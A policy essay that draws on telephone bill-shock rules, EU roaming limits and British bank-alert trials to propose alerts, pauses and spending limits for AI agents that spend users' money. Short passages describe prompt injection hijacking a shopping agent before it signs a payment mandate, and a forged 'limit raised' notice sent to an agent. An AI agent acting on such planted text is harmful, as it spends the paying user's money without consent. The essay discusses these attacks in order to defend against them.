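# Protecting consumers when AI agents spend their money: what telephone bill-shock rules teach

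## Unexpected phone bills and unexpected AI agent bills

Bill shock is a sudden, unexpected rise in a bill from usage the customer did not know would cost extra. The term comes from mobile telephony. Around 2010, American customers were finding that they owed hundreds or thousands of dollars after a trip abroad or a month of heavy texting. Regulators in Europe and the United States turned to warnings and spending limits. AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and accounts without a person approving each step. It can run up charges for the AI model, call paid services on the user's account and buy goods with the user's card, and the user may see the total only afterwards.

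### Why phone bills came as a surprise

According to the Government Accountability Office's *FCC Needs to Improve Oversight of Wireless Phone Service* (2009), most American customers at the time signed a contract for a monthly bundle of minutes and text messages. Calls within the bundle cost nothing extra, but beyond it, or on a foreign network, the carrier charged by use. The phone worked the same way after the price changed. Few people could judge how much data a video would use, and the total came with the next monthly bill. The carrier was in effect extending open-ended credit, since it kept supplying the service and adding to the debt. Prepaid customers could lose only the amount they had paid in advance.

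Complaints to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, show what this could lead to. The FCC's *White Paper on Bill Shock* (2010) describes a customer whose monthly bill had never exceeded $59 and who then received one for $8,553 for internet use. Another owed $5,312 in roaming charges, the fees for using a foreign network, after three weeks in Europe. A child on a family plan that allowed 300 texts a month sent about 2,000, and the account holder faced a $300 charge. The FCC used "bill shock" to cover more than metered use. *Statement of Chairman Julius Genachowski* defines it as any sudden, unexpected increase without a change of plan, and the white paper also lists expired promotional rates and undisclosed taxes among the causes.

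### How common it was

In a telephone survey of 3,005 adults for the FCC in April and May 2010, 17% of those with a personal cell phone said their bill had at some time jumped from one month to the next although they had not changed their plan. The FCC estimated that this had happened to 30 million Americans, or one in six mobile users. Next TV's *FCC Survey Estimates 30 Million Get Bill-Shocked* adds that 84% of these people heard nothing from their carrier as they neared their limit, and 88% heard nothing after the bill went up.

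The size of the increases is less clear than the FCC suggested. When it proposed mandatory alerts that October, its announcement, in the Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes Rules to Help Mobile Phone Users Avoid "Bill Shock"*, said the rise was $50 or more for "more than half" of those affected. The chart in the FCC white paper, dated the day before, gives 10% for rises of $50 to $74, 4% for $75 to $99 and 23% for over $100, a total of 37%. Another 36% had a rise of less than $25. Even excluding the 12% who gave no figure, the share at $50 or more is only 42%. The FCC's statement in May that it was "more than a third" fits these figures better. Consumer Reports (2011) did find that half of the people with an unexpectedly high bill had paid at least $50 more, but its 58,000 respondents were its own subscribers, not a random sample.

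CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, attacked the survey. One of its vice presidents suggested that most of the respondents might be teenagers, but the FCC replied that it had interviewed only adults, according to Fierce Network. Ford reports in *FCC 'bill shock' proceeding draws criticism, praise* that CTIA also complained that only 13% of the sample reported a jump. This is the same finding as the 17% figure, but as a share of all respondents rather than of those with a personal cell phone. Only 80% of respondents had one, according to TV Technology's *FCC Finds Broadband, Wireless Bills 'Shock' Users*, and 17% of 80% is a little over 13%.

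CTIA's stronger objection was that the survey counted increases as small as $1, set no time period, and did not ask whether the customer had used the phone more. Someone who knowingly talked twice as much one month would have been counted as having had bill shock. The 30 million are therefore people who had ever seen a jump in their bill, and an unknown number of them should not have been surprised.

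The GAO had earlier estimated that 34% of users who paid their own bills received unexpected charges during 2008 and early 2009. The FCC attributed the gap between that figure and its own 17% to its survey also including people whose bills someone else paid. This can explain only part of the gap. About 83% of users paid their own bills, so even if everyone in the FCC's 17% did, the share among such users would be only about 20%. The GAO's wording probably mattered more, because "unexpected charges" includes even a fee of a dollar or two. The GAO survey also found that 84% of users were very or somewhat satisfied with their service overall.

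The FCC received 764 complaints about bill shock in the first half of 2010. Two thirds concerned $100 or more, 20% concerned $1,000 or more, and the largest was for $68,505. In *Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell*, McDowell compared the 764 complaints with an estimated 295 million subscribers. That comparison understates the problem, since the GAO's results suggest that most people with a wireless problem would not complain to the FCC. The white paper acknowledges that complaints cannot show how common bill shock is, but they do show how large a single loss could become when nothing stopped it. The rules that followed had to address both common small surprises and rare ruinous ones.

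### How an AI agent spends money

An agent's first expense is the model, which AI companies price in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a word fragment. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out that "Damascus" might be one token or four, and that the user cannot verify how the company's system split it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $50 per million output tokens, which it writes.

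Even at these low prices, an agent's bill can grow quickly because the agent works in rounds. In each round the model reads the record so far, writes a response and calls a tool, for instance to open a file. The result joins the record, and in the next round the model reads all of it again. Suppose that each round adds 2,000 tokens. After *n* rounds the model has read 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which is about 2.6 million after 50 rounds and 10.1 million after 100. At $10 per million tokens, the reading costs about $26 for 50 rounds and $101 for 100, so doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the cost. AI companies reduce this cost by discounting text the model has already read. Anthropic, for example, charges between a fortieth and a tenth of its normal input price for such text, depending on the model. At a tenth, the two runs would cost roughly $3.50 and $12. To work out the bill beforehand,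 a user would need to know the discount, the number of rounds and the length of each, and the last two are not known until the agent has finished.

The agent cannot give a good estimate either. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software-repair problems. The most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models systematically underestimated their own usage, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Extra spending often did not improve the results. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and in the most expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Under the usual pricing, users also pay for failed attempts.

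A later experiment, reported in Smékal's *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), is somewhat more encouraging. It ran a newer model 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Predictions for a task the model had not yet tried were off by a median of 161%. One trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, though a budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover nine cases in ten. Both experiments concern coding, where a trial run is harmless, whereas a trial run of a purchase could spend the consumer's money.

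The second kind of spending goes to paid tools and online services. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus tokens for the text that comes back, and between 3 cents and $1.92 for each 20-minute session in a rented computing environment. OpenAI also charges for the tokens used by "delegated workers", which are additional agents that take on part of a job. Other firms' services, such as cloud servers, usually require an API key, a secret code that lets software use the service at the key owner's expense. The firm cannot tell from the key alone whether the owner or an agent has used it. An agent that starts a cloud server and does not shut it down can leave the owner paying for an idle machine.

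The third kind is the ordinary purchase, for which the agent needs a payment credential (a card number, bank login or substitute code that lets its holder make payments). In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent buying a laptop. The user's agent finds a merchant's agent, and the two check each other's identity. The merchant's agent confirms the stock, the user's agent pays within its authorised limits, and the merchant ships the laptop. Those limits may be set in a mandate, a recorded instruction specifying what an agent may buy, up to what price and until when. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Much of this buying still happens on ordinary shop websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes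 that one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and returned the purchase to the merchant's own page, where only the agent records the terms displayed.

### The parties to an agent's spending

A phone bill involved a customer, a carrier and sometimes a foreign network. An agent's spending can involve five or more parties. The user sets the task and ultimately pays, the AI company runs the model, the merchant sells the goods, and the issuer, a bank or other company, provides the user's card or account. Often there is also an app maker, such as the developer of a travel planner or coding tool, which rents a model from the AI company and resells it at its own price. One firm can fill two of these roles. For example, when a person uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the AI company and the app maker.

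| Kind of spending | What the charge depends on | Who charges | Who can refuse the next charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | AI company, or the app that resells its model | AI company or app |
| Paid tools and services | Searches, calls, minutes of computing | AI company or outside service, often through an API key | The service, or the user by cancelling the key |
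| Purchases | Price of the goods | Merchant, through the issuer | Issuer or merchant |

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

Both causes of phone bill shock are also present when AI agents spend money. Users learn the cost of a task only when it is over, and credit is open-ended wherever a stored card or API key stays valid until somebody cancels it. The mobile industry has noticed the resemblance. GSMA Intelligence's *Telcos and Tokens* says that unlimited plans sold well because customers no longer feared extra charges, and it expresses doubt that people will find tokens any easier to understand than they found data. A complaint in Fortune (2026) about a weekend of agent use that cost $1,000 is that there is "no refund button".

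Agents, however, can run up a bill faster. The traveller who owed $5,312 took three weeks to do so, while an agent can work through the night, share its task among other agents, and spend a card's whole limit in one order. Phones could also cause charges on their own, and the FCC's *Empowering Consumers to Avoid Bill Shock; Consumer Information and Disclosure* (2010) asked whether carriers should explain how to turn off device functions that caused roaming charges. But a phone that fetched data by itself did so within narrow bounds, whereas an agent decides what to do next, including what to buy.

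A user's judgment is a poor guide to what an AI agent will cost. A telephone caller at least knew that a long call would cost more than a short one. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use on each problem with experts' estimates of how long a human would need to solve it. They found that 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The closest telephone precedent may be the child with the 2,000 texts, where the person running up the charges was not the one who paid, though a parent could at least talk to the child.

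Strangers can also take over an agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or message that tricks the agent into following their instructions. Signed mandates do not remove this danger, because a purchase that results from an injection can still look properly authorised. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* reports that researchers who attacked Google's payment protocol found that the signatures could work as designed while an injection altered the agent's reasoning before it signed anything.

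Alerts also protect users of AI agents less well than they protect phone customers. A text warning that the allowance is nearly gone works for phone customers because the person who reads it is usually the one using the phone and can hang up. An agent's user may be asleep when the alert arrives, while the agent keeps working. Sending the alert to the agent instead may not stop the spending, because the agent receives it as more text to weigh against its task. If the agent obeyed such messages without question, an attacker could send it a forged notice that the user had raised the limit.

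For a rule-maker, the hardest difference between phone bills and agent bills is that no single firm controls agent spending. A phone company sold the service, metered it, set the price, sent the bill and could cut off the line, so the regulator had one firm to address. Roaming was a partial exception, because the FCC had to ask whether alerts would need the foreign network's cooperation. With AI agents, several firms share these jobs, and each sees only part of the spending. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the card system as a fairly reliable backstop, since the issuer will refuse a purchase beyond the credit limit and can often reverse a mistaken one. But a credit limit is usually far above what a user meant to spend on any one task, and reversing a purchase does not refund the tokens the agent used to make it.

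Suppose a user tells a travel app to spend no more than $300 on a weekend away. The card issuer sees a $280 hotel booking and approves it. The AI company supplies $15 worth of tokens, which the app charges to the user's account, and a mapping service charges $12 to the user's API key. The weekend has cost $307, but the card issuer, the AI company and the mapping service each lacked the figures they needed to refuse.

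## Deciding which charges the rules cover and whether they bind

Before requiring an alert or a spending limit, a regulator has to decide which charges the rule covers, which customers it protects and which firms must obey it. It also has to choose between passing a law and accepting a promise from the industry. For mobile phone bills, the European Union passed a law, while the United States drafted one but then accepted a promise from the industry instead.

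### The American proposal

The EU adopted its rules in June 2009 for customers who used their phones in other member countries. Carriers had to text these customers the roaming prices free of charge, warn them when their data use approached a limit, and stop data service at the limit until the customer asked to continue. In *Comment Sought on Measures Designed To Assist U.S. Wireless Consumers* (2010), published that May, the FCC asked whether anything prevented American carriers from doing the same. It asked about roaming and also about monthly bundles of minutes and texts used at home, which the EU rules did not cover.

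The carriers opposed a mandate, arguing that customers already had plenty of tools, that a single rule would limit choice and discourage new tools, and that changing billing systems would be expensive. Consumer groups replied that many tools cost extra, required customers to sign up, or worked only for people who kept checking their balance. The evidence in the FCC's *Empowering Consumers to Avoid Bill Shock* (2010) mostly supports the consumer groups. AT&T sent no alerts for voice calls and told customers about extra texts only after charging for them. Verizon Wireless sent its alerts around the 20th day of the billing cycle, too late for anyone who had used up the allowance in the first week. The FCC found no technical obstacle to alerts, and U.S. Cellular, which was smaller than the four largest carriers, already sent them.

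In October 2010 the FCC proposed a rule requiring carriers to alert customers when they were approaching their monthly allowance, when they had reached it and would start paying extra, and when they were about to incur roaming charges. Carriers would also have had to publicise any tools they offered for limiting use. The draft had no cut-off like the European one, and the FCC only asked whether it should make carriers offer customers a cap.

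The FCC's proposal covered fewer charges than the agency's survey had counted as bill shock. It covered increases that timely information about usage could prevent and left out those caused by confusion about plan terms, which the FCC meant to address separately. The same test works well for AI agents. A timely alert can stop an agent from using more tokens or making more paid searches, so these charges belong under a rule on alerts and limits. If a subscription doubles in price after a trial period, the remedy is clear disclosure when the customer signs up.

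The FCC was less sure which firms to cover. Its draft rule left the definition of "mobile service provider" blank, and the agency asked whether to include companies that sold mobile data but no ordinary phone service. Its authority over all of them was fairly clear, because it licenses radio frequencies and can attach conditions to a licence. An AI company doesn't need a radio licence to sell tokens, so a rule on agent spending would need a different legal basis, such as consumer protection or payments law.

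The agency also considered exempting prepaid carriers and small, regional and rural carriers. Prepaid carriers argued that their customers could not, by definition, receive a suddenly larger bill, but some consumer groups wanted those customers to get alerts anyway, to help them avoid buying more minutes. New billing software might cost small, regional and rural carriers too much. One definition the FCC mentioned counted a wireless company as small if it had 1,500 employees or fewer. That would have exempted many firms, including 804 of the 807 paging companies in business throughout 2002, all with fewer than 1,000 employees. The FCC also raised the possibility of giving small carriers more time to comply instead.

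### How the rule became a promise

The industry already had a voluntary code, which CTIA had introduced in 2003. By April 2010, 31 carriers had joined. Members promised to disclose their prices and terms, and could display a seal if they certified each year that they were complying. CTIA announced an update in July 2010, while the FCC was considering what to do, but the new version still did not require carriers to send alerts or offer ways to set limits. The FCC concluded that the code was not enough because some carriers had not joined, no independent body checked compliance, and nobody could enforce the code.

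A year later the FCC accepted a stronger version of the same code. In October 2011 the carriers agreed, through CTIA, to send free alerts for voice, text, data and international roaming, without customers having to sign up. They agreed to introduce at least two of the four kinds within a year and all of them by April 2013. The participating carriers served about 97% of American wireless customers. The promise applied to postpaid customers, who pay after using the service, so the prepaid carriers in effect got the exemption they had asked for. Carriers also agreed to publicise their tools for limiting use, but they did not agree to cut anyone off.

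The agreement dealt with two of the FCC's complaints about the earlier code, since it included alerts and nearly every large carrier took part. Enforcement remained weak. The FCC set its draft rule aside while it watched whether the carriers complied, and never adopted it. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2017) still listed the proposal as pending, with no action since November 2010 and the next step "undetermined". The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2018), published the following January, no longer lists it.

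The bill-shock proceeding stayed open for years after that. In 2025 the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Termination of Certain Proceedings* listed it among 2,057 inactive proceedings. That December the agency closed 2,048 proceedings, according to Radio World's *The FCC Gives the Boot to More Dormant Dockets*, and the closures took effect on January 30, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The few that Radio World names as kept open concern radio, so the bill-shock proceeding was almost certainly among those closed.

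### What a promise can and cannot do

The European rules have always been legally binding. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, and national regulators can penalise carriers that break them. The EU renewed the roaming rules in 2012 and again in 2022. They require more of carriers than the American code does, because they include a cut-off, set by default at about €50. But they cover only roaming, while the American code also covers ordinary use at home.

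A promise is also faster than a rule. The American carriers promised all four alerts by two and a half years after the FCC's proposal, and they avoided the lawsuits that a final rule might have brought. But they made the promise while the FCC had a draft rule ready, and they were few enough that one trade association could speak for nearly all of them. The carriers may well have kept sending alerts after the FCC lost interest in the rule, but a customer who did not receive one had no FCC rule to rely on.

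The case for relying on promises from AI companies is mixed. A handful of companies sell most of the leading models and could agree on common alerts quickly. Their promise might also be easier to enforce than the carriers' was. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise. The law governing the agency exempts telephone companies when they act as common carriers (firms that must serve the public on equal terms), and AI companies generally have no such exemption. But a promise binds only the companies that make it, and they can usually withdraw it for the future.

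The makers of apps that resell AI models are harder to bring into an agreement because they are numerous and often new, and some earn more when an agent uses more tokens. A voluntary code would probably attract the careful ones and miss those whose customers most need protection. It would be sensible to let the AI companies agree on technical details, such as the format of an alert, and to put the basic duties to warn and to stop into law.

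### Why the exemption for machines does not fit agents

The EU's 2012 roaming regulation and its 2022 successor exempt machine-to-machine devices, such as smart meters and truck trackers, from the alerts and cut-off for mobile data. The exemption makes practical sense because nobody would read a text message sent to a tracker, the customer is usually a business that buys many connections under one contract, and a cut-off could disable a tracker mid-journey.

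An AI agent can look like the machine-to-machine devices that the roaming rules exempt. The EU's 2018 telecoms code describes machine-to-machine services as automated transfers of data between devices or software applications with little or no human involvement, which fits an agent that calls a paid search service all night fairly well. The roaming exemption concerns mobile data, so it does not by itself affect charges for tokens or purchases. But if lawmakers copied it into a law on agent spending, they could remove protection from people whose agents work unattended, who are the most likely to be surprised by the charges.

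Most of the reasons for the exemption do not apply to a consumer's agent. A smart meter sends small and fairly predictable amounts of data, whereas an agent's token use is hard to predict even for a task it has done before. The agent may be a poor recipient for an alert, but the person who has to pay can read one. The FCC faced the same split between user and payer on family plans, and asked how carriers should send alerts when several lines shared one plan. When an agent is doing the spending, the law should require the firm to alert the account holder.

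The European rules also protected consumers when the spending was automatic. They covered data that phones downloaded abroad that the user had not requested, and they required carriers to explain how to switch off the automatic connections. A consumer's AI agent is more like such a phone than like a truck's tracker.

One of the reasons applies to agents too, because stopping an agent halfway can do harm, for instance if it has booked the flight but not the hotel. That is a reason to design the stop carefully. An exemption would be easier to defend for a company that runs hundreds of agents under a negotiated contract and has staff to watch the spending.

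### Prepaid credits and flat plans

AI services can sell credits in advance, much as carriers sold prepaid minutes. If the service stops when the credits run out, the customer cannot lose more than the balance, and the prepaid carriers' argument holds. The argument fails if the account tops itself up from a stored card, because the balance no longer limits what the customer can lose, even if the account is called prepaid. Suppose a user buys $20 of credits and agrees to buy another $20 whenever the balance falls below $5. An agent that spends $30 an hour for eight hours overnight uses $240 and triggers 12 top-ups, so by morning the service has charged the card $260, including the first $20.

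An exemption for prepaid accounts should therefore apply only where spending cannot continue without a new decision by the user. It may also need an upper limit, since someone who loads $500 for the year could lose it all in one night. Even a small prepaid balance can cause trouble if it runs out during a long task, because the user must buy more credits or abandon work already paid for. The consumer groups wanted alerts on prepaid phones for a similar reason.

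If a flat monthly plan stops or slows the service when the allowance runs out, there is no extra charge to warn about. If the service continues at a price per token, the plan has the same structure as the phone contracts that caused bill shock. Research by Oren Bar-Gill and Rebecca Stone, which the FCC cited, shows how poorly people chose such phone plans. In data from 2001 to 2003, 17% of subscribers exceeded their minutes, by an average of 33%, while 81% used less than their allowance, on average less than half of it. Most people were probably paying for more than they needed, partly as insurance against the extra charges. Choosing the right allowance is likely to be harder with agents, since users have little idea how many tokens a task will take.

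The rules should cover charges for extra use whether the option to pay for it was on from the start or the customer turned it on later. A service might argue that customers who turned it on have chosen to pay, but someone who turned it on months ago for one urgent job may have forgotten that it is on.

### Hobbyists and very small firms

The stated purpose of the FCC's draft was to protect "consumers", but the alerts were for "subscribers", so a self-employed plumber with one mobile line would probably have received them. Many buyers of AI services are in a similar position. Someone who buys an API key for a weekend project may have to accept terms written for businesses, even when they pay with a personal card.

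A rule that protected buyers only when they act as consumers would be hard to apply, because the same API key might run both a hobby project and a job for a paying client, and the seller could not tell which was which. The EU's telecoms code offers a better model. It extends its rules on contract information to small businesses and non-profit organisations unless they expressly give them up. For agents, a law could protect every account opened on standard online terms and allow businesses with negotiated contracts to opt out in writing. A larger firm that forgot to opt out would receive some unnecessary alerts, but that would be much less harmful than leaving a hobbyist unprotected.

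Small size is a poor reason to exempt firms that sell agent services. Having few employees doesn't mean that little money is at risk, since a company with five employees can resell tokens to thousands of customers. If the law exempted such a company, its customers might have no protection, because the AI company behind the app does not see their individual bills. Regulators could reasonably give small app makers longer to comply, and could require AI companies to supply them with ready-made tools for tracking and limiting each customer's use.

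### Agents run by the AI company and agents run by the user

When an AI company runs the agent on its own computers, it is in much the same position as a phone company. It measures the tokens the agent uses, usually knows which of its own paid tools the agent has used, and can stop the work. A rule can require it to warn the customer and enforce a limit on everything it charges for. But it may not see what the agent spends elsewhere with the customer's card or API keys.

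Many people instead run an agent program on their own computer and connect it to a model with an API key. Some of these programs are free, and their developers may be volunteers who never see a customer's bill and cannot stop a charge, so it would make little sense to give them the duties of a phone company. The AI company still measures the tokens used through the key, though it may not know that an agent is using them. If its duties applied only to services sold as "agents", a user could lose protection by choosing a different program. The law should therefore place the duty on any firm that measures and charges for the use, whatever software the customer uses. A user who also runs the model at home has no tokens to pay for, but the card issuer and any paid services would still have duties for their own charges.

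## Warning the user before the money is spent

An alert tells users that their spending has reached a set level, but it does not stop the spending. It helps only if the person who pays sees it in time and can act on it. Anyone writing an alert rule has to decide what level triggers the alert, how quickly the firm must send it and through what channel, what it must contain, who receives it, and whether customers have to sign up for it.

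### How early the warning comes

The EU's 2009 roaming rules required carriers to notify customers who had used 80% of an agreed limit on mobile data. In the United States, Cooper and Weintraub (2010), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *CFA Supports FCC Rules to Protect Consumers from "Bill Shock"*, asked for the same 80% threshold for minutes, texts and data. The FCC left the percentage open in its proposal, asking whether one warning at 80% would be enough or customers should get another at 90% or 95%, and how much extra messages would burden small carriers. U.S. Cellular already texted its customers at 75% and again at 100%.

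The American carriers' code calls for two alerts for each allowance, one when customers approach it and one when they exceed it (Consumer Reports, 2012). The code doesn't define "approach" as a percentage, so each carrier could choose its own threshold. The roaming alert goes out after the phone registers on a foreign network. According to CTIA (2013), the participating carriers met their deadline for introducing the alerts.

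Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code is more precise. The current edition, which the industry body Communications Alliance (2019) amended in 2022, requires carriers to notify customers when they reach 50%, 85% and 100% of their monthly allowance. Plans with unlimited use, and plans that stop or slow the service at the limit, are exempt. Carriers have up to 48 hours to send each notice. Someone who uses a fifth of the allowance every day goes from 85% to 100% in 18 hours, so the 85% warning could arrive after the extra charges have begun. In March 2026 the telecoms regulator, ACMA (2026), decided to replace the code with a standard that it can enforce more directly. The 2019 code applies until the standard begins.

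### What the message contains and who gets it

The FCC asked whether the message sent at the limit should give the price of further use. Cooper and Weintraub wanted the message to include the price, and wanted carriers to stop charging extra until the customer agreed to it. The Australian code requires carriers to give the price of extra use by the time of the last notice before 100%. They must also tell the customer that the figures may be 48 hours old and that they leave out use abroad and calls or texts to other countries. An agent's user also needs to know the price of continuing, how old the total is and which charges it leaves out.

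Under the Australian code, alerts are free and the carrier chooses a channel that suits the service, usually a text message for a mobile plan and perhaps an email for home broadband. A carrier may let customers choose more or fewer alerts or different trigger points, but it must not push them to opt out.

Phone rules dealt less fully with the case where one person uses the service and another pays. The American code covers family plans, according to Verizon's *Full Transparency*, but that does not settle which family member receives the text. The Australian code is more useful here because when a customer says that somebody else will be the phone's main user, the carrier must tell the customer that they remain liable for the charges. An app could give the same warning when a user first connects an agent to a card or API key.

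With AI agents, the warning may go to a company instead of the user. When a travel app rents its model from an AI company, the AI company's customer is the app maker, so any warning about token use goes to the app maker. The traveller will get no warning unless the app maker has to send one.

### Advance notice of a varying debit

The payment rule closest to an alert is section 1005.10(d) of Regulation E, the US regulation on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It applies when a consumer has authorised regular debits and the next one will differ from the last one or the agreed amount. The payee or the bank must then send written notice of the amount and date at least ten days beforehand. The consumer still has time to cancel, because the bank must honour a request to stop the payment received at least three business days before the due date.

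The rule also lets the firm give consumers the option of hearing only about debits that fall outside an agreed range or differ from the last one by more than an agreed amount. Someone whose AI bill is normally between $20 and $40 could choose to hear only about bills outside that range.

Regulation E's notice requirement covers little of what agents spend. It applies only to debits that recur at "substantially regular intervals", which excludes a one-off purchase by an agent and probably also an automatic top-up when a balance runs low. It does not cover credit card charges. Where it does apply, as with a monthly debit for token use, the notice comes after the agent has used the tokens, so the consumer can stop the debit but still owes the money.

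### Whether people act on alerts

The best evidence comes from British banks. Customers whose balance falls below zero borrow through an overdraft, often without noticing, and pay for it. Customers agree an arranged overdraft with the bank beforehand, while an unarranged one usually costs more. Sometimes the bank refuses the payment instead and charges a fee for the attempt. The evidence on phones is harder to apply because it depends on how carriers changed their prices in response to alerts. Grubb, in *Selected Articles on Regulation and Cellular Phone Bill Shock*, summarises a simulation suggesting that customers could have ended up worse off.

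The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, found that annual summaries of charges had no effect. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a banking app reduced their unarranged overdraft charges by 5% to 8%, and those who signed up for both reduced them by 24%. These customers chose to sign up, so others might respond differently.

*Sending out an SMS* (Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) examines two banks that automatically enrolled customers in text alerts. Charges for failed payments fell by 21% to 24%, and charges for unarranged overdrafts fell by 25%. The alerts helped people who rarely incurred charges the most, as they could avoid as much as half of them. Heavy users still incurred most of theirs.

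*Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports a later randomised experiment with two large banks and more than a million customers, run between November 2017 and April 2018. The banks randomly chose which customers received a particular alert, and most of the groups that received one had about 34,000 to 38,000 people. The trial of the first alert in the table ended after two months because a 2017 order by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was about to make that alert compulsory. The other trials ran for five months, and everyone in them already received the compulsory alerts.

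| What triggered the alert | Effect on charges |
|---|---|
| Customer had entered an unarranged overdraft, or a payment was about to fail, with a deadline for paying money in | Unarranged charges 13% to 18% lower, or £0.36 to £0.46 a month per customer |
| Customer had started using an arranged overdraft | Total charges 2.7% lower at one bank; 7.3% lower at the other, where the alert was one of a set |
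| Customer was within £50 of the arranged limit | No detectable effect |
| Balance fell below £100, customer had only an unarranged overdraft | 4.6% lower at one bank; no detectable effect at the other |
| Balance fell below £100, customer had no overdraft | No detectable effect |

Alerts clearly worked when they arrived just before a charge. *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these alerts save £170 million to £240 million a year across the market. Alerts sent earlier, when the balance was merely low, added no statistically significant benefit, although the data do not rule out a worthwhile effect.

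False alarms may explain part of the difference. Adams and colleagues tested possible triggers against past transactions. Among customers without an arranged overdraft, a warning at £50 would have come before 69% to 80% of overdrafts and given customers an average of about 1.4 days to act, but only 15% or 16% of those warnings would have been followed by an overdraft. A warning at £150 would have caught more overdrafts and given customers about 2.7 days, but only 11% or 12% of those warnings would have been followed by an overdraft. A customer who gets seven or eight needless warnings for each useful one may stop reading them.

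The later alerts also gave customers a deadline for paying money in to avoid the charge, and the data show that customers did so. The number of unarranged overdrafts that led to a charge fell by 8%, while the number lasting a single day, which cost nothing, rose. The trials did not separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of fewer false alarms, but they suggest that an agent's user needs both a warning and time to decide while the bill does not grow. The only way to provide that time is to pause the agent.

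Alerts are also no substitute for a limit. Even the most effective alerts left more than 80% of unarranged charges in place. At one bank, heavy users who got an alert on entering an arranged overdraft saved nothing and kept paying an average of more than £27 a month.

### On unless the customer turns it off

Before automatic enrolment, between 3% and 8% of British bank customers had signed up for any alert. Adams and colleagues also tested a halfway option, emailing 141,387 customers to encourage them to register for a low-balance alert, but only 9.1% did. When the banks enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 90% and 99% kept the setting. The low-balance alert did not reduce charges under either approach in the trial that compared them, so the comparison shows only how many people each approach reaches.

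That is still a strong reason to switch agent alerts on by default. The American carriers did so for phones and let customers opt out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wireless providers heed regulators' call to end bill shock*. The case is stronger for agents because a new user has no past bills to suggest that an alert would be useful.

### What an agent spends before the user replies

The cost of a slow reply is the agent's spending rate multiplied by the time the user takes to answer. The middle row below is the earlier example of an agent that spends $30 an hour, and the last row could be ten such agents sharing a job.

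| Spending rate | Reply after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour | $0.25 | $3 | $24 |
| $30 an hour | $2.50 | $30 | $240 |
| $300 an hour | $25 | $300 | $2,400 |

If a firm took the full 48 hours the Australian code allows, the $30-an-hour agent would spend another $1,440 before the alert went out. Alerts about agents' spending have to go out within minutes, and even a prompt alert is out of date if the firm's usage count runs late.

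An alert at a fixed percentage of the budget also works badly. On a $100 budget, an alert at 80% leaves $20, which gives the user nearly seven hours to respond if the agent spends $3 an hour, 40 minutes if it spends $30 an hour, and four minutes with the ten agents. To give the user an hour at $30 an hour, the alert has to go out when $30 is left, at 70%. To cover eight hours of sleep at that rate, it would have to go out when $240 is left, which is more than the whole budget.

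An agent also spends faster as a long task goes on. In the earlier example of 100 rounds costing about $101, the agent doesn't reach half the total until round 71, and it reaches 80% in round 90. If each round takes 30 seconds, an alert at 80% leaves the user five minutes, half of what steady spending would leave. Discounts for text the model has already read lower the bill but move the 80% point by only about one round.

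A rule could therefore base the warning on time as well as money. For example, it could require a warning when 80% of the budget is spent or when the rest would run out in an hour at the current rate, whichever comes first. The firm would have to update its estimate of the time left as the rate rises.

### When the agent should pause and wait

After alerting the user, the agent can keep working if the budget will probably last until the user replies. Otherwise, it should pause when the money runs out. The EU's roaming rules for mobile data used much the same sequence of warning and cut-off.

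Waiting adds little to the token bill, because the app can save the record of the work and carry on later. If the discount for repeated text has lapsed by then, the model has to read the record again at full price. In the 100-round example, that is 200,000 tokens, or $2. But the app also has to close any computer it has rented for the agent. At OpenAI's highest listed price of $1.92 per 20-minute session, renewing the session throughout an eight-hour pause would add $46 to the bill.

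Purchases need a different approach, because an agent can spend the whole amount in one step and an alert afterwards comes too late to prevent the loss. The agent should ask before any purchase that is outside its mandate or that the user could not easily reverse. A fare may go up or a room may sell out while the agent waits for an answer, so users could choose beforehand what happens if they do not reply within, say, half an hour, though not buying is the safer default.

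A pause is also sensible when a task costs far more than expected, even if it stays within budget. In Smékal's coding experiment, pausing at twice the cost predicted from one trial run would have interrupted at most about one task in ten. Other kinds of work may be less predictable, so firms would have to set the threshold from their own data.

### Too many alerts

In a telephone survey of 4,007 bank customers from the British trials, between 86% and 91% of those receiving alerts, depending on the group, thought the number was about right, and at most 5% thought they got too many. But these customers heard from one bank about their balance, whereas an agent's user may hear from the app, the card issuer and every paid service the agent calls. If someone gave an agent ten tasks a day, each with its own budget, the three Australian notices for each budget could add up to 30 messages a day, not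 counting requests for permission to buy.

Customer approval also doesn't show that a firm's alerts work. Between 84% and 90% of those surveyed called the alerts helpful, including people who received the low-balance warnings that mostly failed to reduce charges.

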